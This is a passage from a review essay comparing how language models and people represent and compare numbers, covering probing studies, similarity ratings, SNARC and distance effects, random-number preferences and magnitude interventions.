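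*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) shows how often this kind of gap may arise in larger models. The researchers studied two-digit addition and multiplication in three models of 6 to 8 billion parameters, probing for quantities such as the operands, their digits and the carry. A probe could detect the quantity in 89% of the cases they tried. When they compared possible shapes, including a straight line and a circle, every strongly supported result was either a torus or a helix whose radius changes with the value. After removing related quantities from the hidden states, they found that, by their criterion, only 19% of the shapes belonged to the quantity the probe had detected, and the rest came from something related to it.

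*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct represents two-digit numbers along a curve but compares them mostly by their positions along single directions. The spacing along those directions is likely to matter more than the curve's overall shape for whether a model's answers show a distance or ratio effect.

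## Numbers as quantities and numbers as strings

The characters 911 can stand for a quantity, as in 911 apples, or serve as a label, as in the American emergency telephone number. Text contains both uses, and a model trained on it has to infer from context which one applies. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues found in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) that models mix the two, treating 331 as close to 231 partly because the numerals share their last two digits.

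People also treat some numbers as labels. In *The number 747 is named faster after seeing Boeing*, Brysbaert, Alameda and Cuetos (2003) found that people read 747 aloud faster after the word "Boeing" than after an unrelated word. They concluded that people can name a number without first retrieving the quantity it represents. A model's sensitivity to the characters in a number therefore isn't enough to show that it processes numbers differently from people.

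### Two kinds of distance

Levenshtein edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. Write a′ for the string a without its first character. Then

d(a, b) = d(a′, b′) if a and b start with the same character

d(a, b) = 1 + min{d(a′, b), d(a, b′), d(a′, b′)} if they do not

and the distance from an empty string is the length of the other string. Turning 331 into 231 takes one substitution. Turning 331 into 357 takes two, because the first digits already match.

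For numerical distance, Marjieh and colleagues used a formula based on logarithms:

d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|ln x − ln y|)

They also added a tiny constant to each number so that the formula would work for 0. The two kinds of distance put 331 closest to different numbers:

| Compared with 331 | Difference | Gap in logarithms | Numerical distance | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 231 | 100 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 1 |
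| 357 | 26 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 2 |

Leaving out the tiny constant, the numerical formula simplifies to

d(x, y) = (larger − smaller) / larger

This is the distance between the two numbers on an evenly spaced line, divided by the larger number, so a good fit is evidence of a ratio effect but not of logarithmic spacing.

### Similarity ratings for a million pairs

Marjieh and colleagues asked six models from 2024 to rate the similarity of two numbers on a scale from 0 to 1. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral-8x22B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each model rated every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 in both orders, for a total of a million ratings per model. The researchers chose that range because each model encodes every number in it as a single token, so differences in how the tokenizers split numerals could not affect the results.

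They then predicted the ratings from the two distances. They also repeated the experiment with the numbers written as int(331) or str(331), programmers' notations for treating something as an integer or as a string of characters. The table gives the average share of variation in the ratings (R²) that each distance explained. The last column is the first minus the second.

| Prompt | Both distances | Numerical alone | Edit alone | Gain from adding edit distance |
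|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| int() | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| str() | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

The models' ratings depended mostly on the numbers as quantities and less on their characters. Changing the notation shifted this balance in the expected direction but never eliminated either influence. Even with str(), numerical distance predicted the ratings better than edit distance did. Replacing the numerical formula with the simple difference between the numbers lowered the combined fit for the plain prompt from 0.73 to 0.57, so the ratings depend on ratios.

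It is harder to say that the models were wrong to give these ratings, because the question doesn't specify what kind of similarity it means, and 331 and 231 share their last two digits. When the researchers asked GPT-4o how close two numbers were, instead of how similar, its ratings moved towards those it gave with int(), although shared digits still influenced them. The researchers also collected no ratings from people. Someone who had to rate a long list of such pairs might well rate 331 and 231 as more similar because of their matching digits.

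The researchers also wrote the numbers in base 8 and base 4 for three of the models. In base 4, which uses only the digits 0 to 3, 331 becomes 11023. For the larger Llama model, numerical distance explained 0.78 of the variation in base 10 but only 0.34 in base 4, while the share for edit distance rose from 0.11 to 0.37. For GPT-4o, the share fell from 0.43 to 0.30 for numerical distance and rose from 0.36 to 0.43 for edit distance. Marjieh and colleagues take this as a sign that the string effect generalises to unfamiliar numerals. It may only show that a model relies on the string when it cannot easily work out a numeral's value. Most people would also struggle to see how close 11023 is to 11211 (which is 357), and would notice the shared digits first.

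The researchers trained two linear probes on the smaller Llama model, at the last token before it gave its rating. One probe predicted numerical distance and the other edit distance. On pairs of numbers below 500, the numerical probe's output correlated at 0.92 with numerical distance and 0.39 with edit distance. Even a perfect numerical probe would have correlated at 0.27 with edit distance, because the two distances are themselves correlated, so the 0.39 overstates the interference from the characters. The edit-distance probe was less successful. Its output correlated at 0.65 with edit distance and 0.53 with numerical distance.

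The hidden state at that point contains information about both distances, and a linear probe cannot fully separate them. But the model is about to write its rating there, so the probes may partly be detecting that rating. They are weaker evidence of how the model stores 331 before it has anything to compare it with.

### Choosing a test tube

A task with a right answer shows whether string similarity leads models into error. Marjieh and colleagues gave models a target concentration of a compound, say 785 parts per million, and asked them to choose between test tubes containing 685 and 791. The right answer is 791 because it is closer in value, but 685 shares more digits with the target. They built 6,474 such problems with three-digit numbers and 9,995 with five-digit numbers, and presented each pair of options in both orders.

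| Model | Errors, three digits | Errors, five digits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.86% | 47.03% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.38% | 19.04% |
| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.41% |

GPT-4o almost never chose the test tube with the matching digits, and the larger Llama model chose it more often, even though edit distance explained 36% of the variation in GPT-4o's similarity ratings and only 11% in the Llama model's. A model's similarity ratings are evidently a poor guide to how it will use the same numbers in a decision.

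The smaller Llama model's errors are hard to interpret because guessing would produce errors half the time. The researchers argue that a simple preference for the first or second option cannot explain the results, since it should affect three-digit and five-digit problems equally. That is fair, but a model could also guess more often when the numbers are longer. In the problem with 331, 231 and 357, the researchers could settle the matter by replacing 231 with 228, which is about as far from 331 but shares no digits with it. If the errors disappeared, that would show that the shared digits had caused them.

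Notation can also cause errors when the numerals do not look misleadingly similar. Yuchi and colleagues found that models compared two numerals in the same notation with 100% accuracy. When one numeral was in scientific notation, as in 5.7 × 10² against 580, seven open models scored between 50% and 70%. Two of them, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, almost always chose the second number, which suggests that they were not comparing the numbers at all.

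### A jump at 10 and at 100

A number's written form might affect a model through its length in digits as well as through edit distance. The studies that sample numbers around powers of ten confound length with magnitude. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* directly tests whether models put extra distance between 9 and 10, or between 99 and 100. The term "categorical perception" comes from research on speech, where people distinguish two sounds more easily if they fall on opposite sides of a category boundary.

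The study covers six models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters. The researcher put the numbers 4 to 20 into sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed", averaged the hidden states for each number over four sentences, and measured the distance between every pair. He then compared two predictions. The first was the gap between the numbers' logarithms. The second was

predicted distance = |ln x − ln y| + 1 if exactly one of the numbers is below 10

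and otherwise just the logarithmic gap. Under the first prediction, 9 and 10 are about as far apart as 10 and 11. Under the second, they are more than ten times as far apart.

The second prediction fitted better in all six models, at every layer in the range chosen for the main test. The same was true for the numbers 70 to 130, with a boundary at 100. The table shows how much the extra distance raised the rank correlation with the models' actual distances. The middle column comes from a control with made-up words.

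| Model | Gain at 10 | Gain with made-up words | Gain at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.319 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.032 | 0.004 | 0.305 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.060 | 0.005 | 0.268 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.063 | 0.004 | 0.279 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.035 | 0.017 | 0.162 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.087 | 0.007 | 0.476 |

For the control, the researcher replaced the numbers with seventeen words such as "glorp" and "blicket". When he gave the models no order for the words, their hidden states showed none. When he listed the order first, the hidden states followed it closely, and adding extra distance at the matching position still improved the fit slightly. The list has no boundary there, so the fit can improve this much without one. In the tuned Llama model and in Qwen, this improvement was about half the size of the one at 10 for numbers, so the evidence for a jump at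 10 is modest in those two models. The gains at 100 are far too large to explain this way.

Other controls support a real jump. Adding an imaginary boundary at 15 made the fit worse in every model. Adding one at 150 improved it slightly, by 0.012 to 0.042. By the study's own account, this is not a clean null result, but the improvement is far smaller than the gains at 100. The lengths of single steps also support a jump. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.42 to 2.29 times as long as the average of the other steps, whereas a logarithmic line would give a ratio of about 1.05. At 15, the ratio was close to 1.

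Temperatures showed no jump at 22°C, roughly where people stop calling the weather cold. The study concludes that the jumps come from the format of the numerals, because 21 and 23 fall into different meaningful categories, cold and hot, but have the same format. But the boundary between cold and hot is vague, so this is a weak test of whether meaning could also produce a jump.

The two Llama models complicate the format explanation. In the other four, 9 takes one fewer token than 10, but Llama has a single token for each, so it must have learned the difference from how people use the numerals. For example, many style guides tell writers to spell out numbers below ten, which would make the digits 4 to 9 appear in different contexts than the numerals 10 to 20. The numbers 10 and 100 are also especially common round numbers. Testing for a jump between 199 and 200, where the first digit changes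 but the length doesn't, would help separate these explanations.

### Does the jump affect the model's answers?

The researcher also asked the models whether each number had one digit or more. Gemma switched answers exactly at 10, and Qwen at 11 or 12. The other four did not show the boundary in their answers, and the study describes them as having the category internally but being unable to report it. This is a generous reading of the failures, because a model that mishandles the question may still have the answer. Phi was at chance even when asked which of two numbers was larger, Mistral mostly chose options by their position, and the base Llama model had no training in answering such questions.

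When asked to choose the larger of two numbers, four of the models were right at least 99.9% of the time, which ruled out the planned tests of accuracy. The gap between the logits of the two options still varied. In the tuned Llama model, it averaged 8.39 for pairs on opposite sides of a boundary and 7.77 for pairs on the same side with matching logarithmic distances. The difference was smaller but statistically significant in Mistral (10.59 against 10.16), Gemma (8.63 against 8.44) and Qwen (20.94 against 20.70). It appeared mainly when the two numbers were fairly far apart. Phi showed no difference.

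Finally, the researcher changed the tuned Llama model's hidden states along the direction that best separated numbers below 10 from the rest. At layer 5 this raised the logit gap by 0.62, while random directions changed it by only about 0.01. At layer 8 it lowered the gap by 0.24. At layer 16, where the jump was clear in the hidden states, the effect was just 0.02.

So the jump is easiest to see in layers where changing it has little effect. The early effects are real, but they may not come from digit count. One-digit numbers are also smaller than two-digit numbers, so a direction that separates 4 to 9 from 10 to 20 will tend to encode magnitude as well. Repeating the intervention with a direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers after removing magnitude would show whether the model was using digit count or magnitude.

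### How people compare longer numbers

When people compare a two-digit number with a fixed standard, the units digit affects their speed even when the tens digit is enough to answer. Hinrichs, Yurko and Hu (1981), in *Two-digit number comparison*, found this with 137 undergraduates. Response times fell with the logarithm of the difference between the number and the standard, except in the standard's own decade. With a standard of 55, people were slower throughout the fifties, with response times changing abruptly between 49 and 50 and between 59 and 60.

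Dehaene, Dupoux and Mehler (1990), in *Is Numerical Comparison Digital?*, found the same breaks in French adults. Going from 49 to 50 added 84 milliseconds, compared with an average of 13 for neighbouring steps. The breaks vanished when they changed the standard to 65, but with 66 one returned, adding 170 milliseconds between 70 and 69. They suggest that a repeated digit, as in 55 or 66, draws attention to other numbers that begin with it.

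These breaks are a doubtful parallel for the jumps in the models, because they occur between numbers of the same length and depend on the number that people are comparing against. In *Single-digit and two-digit Arabic numerals address the same semantic number line*, Reynvoet and Brysbaert (1999) found no break where the length changes. In their priming experiments, a 7 and an 11 shown too briefly for people to notice sped up the response to 9 by the same amount, although only 7 has the same number of digits as 9.

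Dehaene and colleagues thought their results fitted a comparison of whole quantities, but they recognized that people might compare the tens and the units at the same time, and that the units might interfere. Nuerk et al. (2001), in *Decade breaks in the mental number line?*, examined this with two kinds of pairs. In a compatible pair, such as 42 and 57, the larger number has both the larger tens digit and the larger units digit. In an incompatible pair, such as 47 and 62, the larger number has the smaller units digit. As *Attention allows the SNARC effect to operate on multiple number lines* explains, people were slower and less accurate on incompatible pairs, even though the two sets were matched for difference and logarithmic distance. If people used only a single line for whole numbers, the units digits should not have caused this interference.

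*Two-Digit Number Processing Is Decomposed and Not Analog*, Sumalvico and Nuerk's review of 63 studies with 68 experiments, found that the effect was large on average, though its size varied a great deal with the design and the participants. Three-digit numbers show a similar pattern. *The differential influence of decades and units* (2008) reports that people were slower when the tens conflicted with the hundreds, as in 372 and 845. A conflict between units and hundreds also slowed them, but mostly when the tens and hundreds agreed.

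How people use a number's digits depends on the task, much as the models' ratings changed with int() and str(). In *The Processing of Two-Digit Numbers Depends on Task Instructions*, briefly seeing part of a number influenced people's judgements of size mainly through the tens digit, and their judgements of odd and even through the units digit. Digit position also matters when people read numbers aloud. According to *Naming Two-digit Arabic Numerals*, people name 28 faster after seeing 18 or 21, which each share a digit with it in the same position, but slower after 82. Edit distance doesn't capture this slowdown, because it puts 82 two steps from 28, the same as an unrelated number such as 35.

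### Which string effects are human-like?

People are influenced by the digits in a number, so a similar influence in a model is weak evidence of human likeness. The evidence is weak because almost any system that reads numerals from text could show some effect of their form. A more useful test is whether the same digits interfere in the same circumstances in models and people.

The closest parallel so far involves units of measurement. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked seven Qwen and Olmo models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" Accuracy was high when the quantities were far apart and fell as they came closer, much like a distance effect. To see why, they tried to predict how strongly a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model preferred one length to the other. The difference between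 the true lengths explained 69% of the variation, while two simple cues, which number was larger and which unit was larger, explained 82%. For lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the cues explained 76% and the true difference only 2%.

When two lengths in different units are nearly equal, the one in the larger unit must have the smaller number, so these cues always favor different answers. Accuracy would therefore fall for close lengths even in a model that doesn't represent the overall length. Sasaki and colleagues also found that changing the model's internal states along directions for the two cues shifted its answers more effectively than doing so for the full quantities.

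This resembles the human compatibility effect because an incomplete cue favors the wrong answer. But the conflict here is between a number and its unit, and a model might handle conflicts between the digits of a single number differently. Neither Marjieh and colleagues nor the digit-boundary study tested compatible and incompatible pairs.

Such a test would be easy to run with logit gaps. Edit distance could not explain a positive result, because changing 42 into 57 and changing 47 into 62 both take two substitutions. Both pairs differ by 15, but their ratios are slightly unequal (1.36 and 1.32), so researchers would need many pairs with matching averages, as in the human experiments. If the gap were still narrower for incompatible pairs, the model would resemble people in a way that a single number line does not predict. Three-digit pairs would be a harder test, because the model would also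 have to show interference from the units mainly when the tens and hundreds agree.

Some results already suggest that language models process numbers differently from people. Levy and Geva found that Llama 3 8B was about equally accurate whether two numbers differed in the hundreds, tens or units. Dehaene and colleagues note that people comparing numbers of three to six digits depend heavily on the position of the first digit that differs. The jump in hidden-state distance between 9 and 10 also has no counterpart in Reynvoet and Brysbaert's priming experiments, although hidden-state distances and priming effects are very different measurements. A fairer comparison would give a model the original task, comparing numbers from 11 to 99 with a standard of 55 and then 65, and check whether its logit gaps change abruptly at the edges of the fifties but not the sixties.

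## What models answer when given psychology experiments in words

Researchers have to rewrite a number comparison task designed for people before giving it to a language model. In the human version, people see numbers on a screen and press one of two keys while a clock measures their response time. A model works only with text, so researchers must describe the display and the keys in words and find a substitute for response time.

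### From a timed task to a prompt

*Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, by Jonathan Shaki, Sarit Kraus and Michael Wooldridge, is an early attempt. In 2023 they looked for five human effects in text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. In place of speed they measured confidence:

confidence = p(correct answer) / total p of the allowed answers

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, and "yes" is correct, its confidence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. When confidence was close to 1 in every condition, the researchers often made the task harder by putting spaces between the letters of a word, as in "o n e". They used the words "left" and "right" in place of the two hands, and capital letters in place of large print.

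GPT-3 gave the same probabilities for the same prompt every time, so the researchers effectively had one participant. To get more data, they varied the format of each question, for example by writing "Question" instead of "Q". Their significance tests treat these variants as separate observations, so the results are weak evidence of whether another model would show the same effect.

A text version can also change what a task measures. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open models text versions of 13 psychological tasks, none of them about comparing numbers. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink and ignore the word it spells. The text version has no ink, so a written label gives the colour. When the word conflicted with the colour, accuracy fell from 98% to 93% in people and from 93% to 56% in models. Both did worse, but the size of the drop in models suggests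 that many of them were failing at something people find easy.

### Numbers, months and letters

Because GPT-3's confidence in its answers to direct comparisons was too high, Shaki and colleagues added a step. The prompt set x to one number word and y to another, then asked whether x was greater or less than y. They tried every pair from one to nine in 120 versions. With the added step, GPT-3's confidence generally rose with the distance between the numbers.

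Shaki and colleagues attribute this to something like a mental number line. They expect writers to compare consecutive numbers more often than distant ones, so frequency alone should have produced the opposite pattern. That expectation is plausible, but they did not count such comparisons in text.

The effect did not extend to other ordered series. GPT-3 showed no distance effect for the first nine letters of the alphabet and a reversed one for the first nine months, where it was more confident about neighbouring months than distant ones. People show distance effects even for orders that have nothing to do with size. In an experiment in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, 40 people learned an arbitrary order of seven items and then judged pairs more accurately when the items were further apart.

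So GPT-3 did not compare ordered things in general the way people do. Perhaps months appear in text mostly in order, which links neighbouring months, while numbers also appear with words such as "large" and "few". Associations with such words could produce a distance effect for numbers without a number line.

### Left and right without hands

People associate small numbers with left and large numbers with right, which is called the SNARC effect. In the first prompt testing for this effect, researchers told GPT-3 that X was 5 and that a word was about to appear. The model was to respond "left" if the word named a number smaller than X and "right" if it named a larger one. Other prompts reversed the rule. Each prompt ended with a number word and the label "Response:". The researchers compared the model's confidence when the rule matched the human association (congruent) with its confidence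 when the rule reversed that association (incongruent). They also tried "down" and "up" as responses.

| Task | Left/right: incongruent | Left/right: congruent | Down/up: incongruent | Down/up: congruent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller or larger than 5 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| The same, answering with symbols | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Odd or even | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Odd or even, plus a size question | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
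| Odd or even, with size to report afterwards | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

In the second task, the model answered with symbols such as "!" and "@", and each symbol also stood for words associated with one of the two directions. Seven of the eight comparisons in which size was relevant showed a significant effect in the same direction as in humans. The exception was the down/up version with symbols.

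Dehaene and his colleagues found the effect in people with a plain odd-or-even task. On that task, GPT-3's left/right result was significant but in the opposite direction. Shaki and colleagues suggest that the effect appears only when number size is relevant to the task, and note that some human experiments found the same. But the effect in people is interesting largely because it can appear when size is irrelevant, and GPT-3 did not reproduce that.

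The positive results show that GPT-3 associates "left" more readily with "two" than with "eight", but not that it arranges numbers in space. It could have learned this association from descriptions of number lines and graphs in text. Shaki and colleagues also consider an indirect link, proposed for people too, in which "right" and "large" are both associated with "good".

"Right" is an awkward word for this test because it also means "correct". In the fourth task, the question "Is the number greater than five?" came just before the number word, so "right" could have meant yes. In the incongruent condition, confidence fell below 0.5, meaning that GPT-3 on average favored the wrong answer, and it may have been partly answering the size question. "Up" doesn't mean yes, but it goes with "greater" in everyday language.

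Other pairs of words could separate these explanations. "West" and "east" keep the direction without the meaning "correct", while "wrong" and "correct" keep that meaning without the direction. Researchers could also change the range of numbers. In people, the side associated with 4 and 5 depends on that range, but a fixed link between words would not change with it. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the SNARC prompts on models from 2025 or 2026, so the result still comes from one old model.

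### Capital letters and irrelevant numbers

People compare the sizes of two animals faster when the larger animal's name is also in larger print, an effect psychologists call the size congruity effect. GPT-3's confidence rose similarly, from 0.67 to 0.74 for one set of animals, when only the larger animal's name was in capitals.

With number words, the result depended on the wording of the question. Confidence rose from 0.79 to 0.83 when the prompt asked which number was "smaller" or "larger", but fell from 0.88 to 0.82 when it asked which was "less" or "greater". This reversal might come from a link between capital letters and the word "larger", since a conflict between two magnitudes should not reverse when the prompt uses a synonym.

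The fifth effect was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. The prompt was computer code that set a variable to a number and then asked for the length of a string of 40 to 60 symbols. GPT-3's average estimate was 41.5 after a small number (10 to 29) and 41.3 after a large one (71 to 90). In three other versions, large numbers lowered the estimates slightly, the opposite of anchoring.

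Later studies did find anchoring. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) describes a comparison with human participants in which high and low anchors shifted the estimates of ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The tasks differed as well as the models. In code, an unused variable is plainly irrelevant to the length of a string, whereas experimenters usually ask people first whether the quantity is above or below the anchor. The null result may therefore be due more to the prompt than to GPT-3.

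### Ratings of years

More recent models have rated how similar two years are. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, adapted the task that Marjieh and colleagues had used for integers. Twelve models rated every pair of years from 1525 to 2524, then rated the same pairs described as numbers. The researchers subtracted each rating from 1 to get a distance, and tried to predict it from the gap between the logarithms, the edit distance, and a new measure centred on 2025:

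d(i, j) = |ln|2025 − i| − ln|2025 − j|| if both years are on the same side of 2025

d(i, j) = ln|2025 − i| + ln|2025 − j| if they are on opposite sides

By this reference distance, 2005 and 2015 are 0.69 apart, but 1605 and 1615 are only 0.02 apart. The table shows the share of variation (R²) that the measures explained in five of the larger models.

| Model | Years: log gap | Years: edit | Years: reference | Numbers: log gap | Numbers: reference |
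|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The reference distance predicted the year ratings best in six of the twelve models. None of the measures explained the ratings from two small Llama models. The reference distance also best predicted GPT-4o's ratings of plain numbers, by a small margin, although that prompt did not mention years.

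Li and colleagues conclude that larger models adopt a subjective reference point near the present and that their sense of time follows Weber's law around it. Their formula is a poor test of this. When two years fall on opposite sides of 2025, it adds the logarithms of their distances from 2025, so it puts 1925 1.6 from 1525 but 9.2 from 2125. Whether two years fall on opposite sides explains about 94% of the variation in the formula's distances, by a calculation that is not in the study. A model that rated past and future years as dissimilar would therefore fit the formula well even if it did not compress distant years at all.

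The researchers also looked for the years that each model distinguished most sharply from their neighbours, a test that does not depend on the formula. Five models had a fairly clear point of sharpest distinction, between 2010 and 2024. This is better evidence that they distinguish recent years most finely. But Li and colleagues found a similar arrangement in separate models that turn text into vectors, and suggest that future years cluster because text records few events in them. Recent years may stand out because people write so much about them.

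The study collected no ratings from people, so its comparison with humans relies on Weber's law rather than human data for the same task.

### Placing numbers on a line

In another classic task, people mark where a number belongs on a line labeled only at its ends. AlQuabeh and colleagues note that young children and people with little schooling tend to space numbers logarithmically, and that schooling makes the spacing more even.

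The number-line task loses much of its value when given in words, because a model asked what percentage of the way from 0 to 1,000 the number 150 lies can divide and answer 15. Evenly spaced answers would show only that the model can do arithmetic. Logarithmically spaced answers would be more informative, because a model that can divide has no obvious reason to give them.

Results for recent models are scarce. In *LEVANTE-bench*, Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) compared models that take both images and text with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12, but left out the number-line items because they were not multiple choice. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every remaining mathematics item right, so the researchers could not check whether the same items were hard for children and for these models.

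### Picking a random number

People asked for a random number have strong preferences. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, cites pooled surveys in which 28.4% of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a digit. To test models, he computed the probability that each would answer with a given number and then stop, which avoids the noise of sampling answers. He measured the distance from an even spread over the numbers 1 to N as

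TV = ½ Σ |P(n) − 1/N|

This distance is 0 when every number is equally likely and close to 1 when the model always gives the same answer. Ansari compared 15 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and tuning raised the distance in every pair. For numbers from 1 to 30, Gemma-3-4B's distance rose from 0.135 to 0.966, and the tuned version chose 17 almost every time.

The next table shows typical preferences for numbers from 1 to 100. In the first three rows, a value of 1 means the share that an even spread would give.

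| Numbers | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 100 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Multiples of 10, except 100 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Other multiples of 5 | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| Odd numbers relative to even ones | 1.16 | 2.09 |

The last row leaves out multiples of 5, the two endpoints and each model's favourite number, so that they don't distort the comparison.

*Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) attributes such biases to human preferences that models reproduce because they predict text. That explanation is incomplete, because in Ansari's results the base models, which are trained only to predict text, show these preferences weakly or not at all. Instruction tuning seems to create or strengthen them, though the comparison is imperfect because the base models saw two worked examples and the tuned models saw none.

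The tuned models' choices also match people's only partly. Between 1 and 10, the models' favourite was 7 in 28 of 33 combinations of model and prompt. Between 1 and 100, their most common favourite was 42, whereas an informal poll of 200,000 people, described in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, found a preference for numbers such as 37 and 73. Multiples of 10 were the least popular choices in that poll, so people may share the tuned models' tendency to avoid them.

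People making up random number sequences repeat a number less often than chance would predict, according to *Indicators of the human origin of numbers* (2024). *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) reports the same tendency in tuned models. *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance* (Harrison, 2024) found that ChatGPT-3.5 repeated numbers even less often than people do.

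These tests provide little evidence about a mental number line, because the choices depend on which numbers seem random, not on how large they are. They do show that a human-like habit with numbers can come from later training, so researchers need base models to test what models learn from text.

### Dots instead of digits

Models that take images allow a direct test of non-symbolic number. *Numerosity VLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on computer-generated pictures of 1 to 100 objects, with twelve possible answers. The best four were right about 95% of the time for 1 to 4 objects, 86% for 5 to 20 and 52% for 20 to 100, and all seven tended to guess too low above 50. This resembles people's exact grasp of small sets followed by rough estimates, but it doesn't fit Weber's law, under which errors grow in proportion to the number. From 5 upwards, neighbouring answers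 differed by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6, so someone who followed the law should be about equally accurate throughout, but the models' average relative error rose from 4% to 17%. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models and found that the largest number of dots they could count with at least 80% accuracy ranged from 3 to 150, although some used hidden reasoning steps and may not have been estimating. Because all these models learned from images as well as text, their successes can't show that text alone teaches a sense of quantity, and their failures don't rule it out, since a model may lose track of the objects before it has any quantity to represent.

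### Have the models read the experiments?

Language models have probably been trained on many papers about the effects that researchers test them for, and may have been trained on the test items themselves. PsyPost raises this second worry about puzzles that models might solve "from memory". It isn't a problem if a model has learned that 9 is larger than 8, because people know that too. The greater concern is that a model might have learned what psychologists found and use those findings to answer as a participant would.

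Shaki and colleagues accept that GPT-3 had probably been trained on such papers, but think it absurd that it could turn a sentence about human response times into the right pattern of probabilities for an unfamiliar prompt. Their null results, which include anchoring, offer some support, because anchoring is among the best-known effects in psychology and a model imitating the literature might have been expected to show it. The argument is weaker for similarity ratings, because a model that has learned Weber's law could apply it when producing a rating.

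New items prevent a model from repeating memorised answers, but it may still have learned the effect in training. A better control is to invent the scale and test a prediction that differs from the famous result. *Geometric and algebraic inference* did this by giving models statements such as "Leo is taller than Max" and asking about people further apart in the order. Distant pairs take more steps to work out, so the researchers predicted the opposite of the usual distance effect. Most models showed the usual effect on familiar scales and the reverse on invented ones. The 40 human participants showed the same reversal with new items, and also took longer over distant pairs.

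A model that had only learned from papers that distant pairs are easier would have failed this test. The prediction was not entirely new, because earlier work had found that models' accuracy fell with distance in other relational problems. But the researchers also trained small networks from scratch on ordering problems alone, and these showed both patterns even though their training data included no text about psychology or numbers. The patterns can therefore arise without imitation, but language models, which do learn from such text, may have acquired them differently.

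Number comparison could be tested in the same way. A prompt based on Krajcsi and Kojouharova's experiment with a gap in the numbers could define new symbols for, say, 2, 3, 4, 11, 12 and 13. People's response times in that experiment did not follow the values closely. A model that did much better at comparing 4 with 11 than 3 with 4 would therefore be less human-like, even though its answers would look more like a textbook distance effect.

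## Whether models use the magnitude information they contain

A probe can show that a model encodes a number's size, but not whether the model uses that size to answer questions. To find out, researchers have to change the encoded size and check whether the answer changes to match.

Even this shows only that the encoded size can affect the answer. The model might also have another method, such as comparing digits, that works just as well without the encoded size. To show that the model depends on the encoded size, researchers would have to remove that information and find that the comparisons fail.

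### Four measurements on the same models

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* reports tests of encoding, behaviour and use in the same models. Its author, the independent researcher Jon-Paul Cacioli, registered his hypotheses before collecting data, so he could not choose his predictions to suit the results.

The two main models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, with 8 and 7 billion parameters. Cacioli also tested the base version of the Llama model, and later added Qwen2.5-7B, which was not in the registered plan. Besides 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, he used 19 durations from one second to one year and 14 distances from one metre to 1,000 kilometres. He measured four things:

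1. Spacing: whether the distances between hidden states fit logarithmic, even or power-law spacing. He averaged each quantity's hidden states over five sentences, such as "The number 30 is a quantity".
2. Behaviour: whether the models' accuracy at picking the larger quantity depends on the ratio of the two quantities or on their difference.
3. Precision: whether the models represent small quantities more finely than large ones.
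4. Use: whether shifting hidden states along a direction linked to magnitude changes the models' answers.

Of the seven registered hypotheses, only the one about logarithmic spacing held in both main models. Five failed in at least one of those models, and Cacioli could not test the remaining one.

Logarithmic spacing fitted better than even spacing in all 96 combinations of two models, three kinds of quantity and 16 layers. Because neighbouring layers of one model have similar hidden states, these amount to only six separate cases. At the layers where Llama's pattern for numbers was clearest, logarithmic spacing explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distances, compared with 14% to 32% for even spacing. For durations, a power law fitted better than a logarithm in 13 of the 32 combinations of model and layer.

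Cacioli defined precision as 1 divided by the distance between a model's representations of neighbouring numbers on his list, and predicted that it would fall as the numbers grew. It fell in Llama but not in Mistral or Qwen. This result is hard to interpret because the numbers go up in uneven steps, such as 90, 100, 150 and 200. With these steps, perfectly logarithmic spacing would give a rank correlation of only about −0.09 between size and precision (a calculation not in the study), so a model with that spacing would probably fail the test.

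### Which quantities the models could compare

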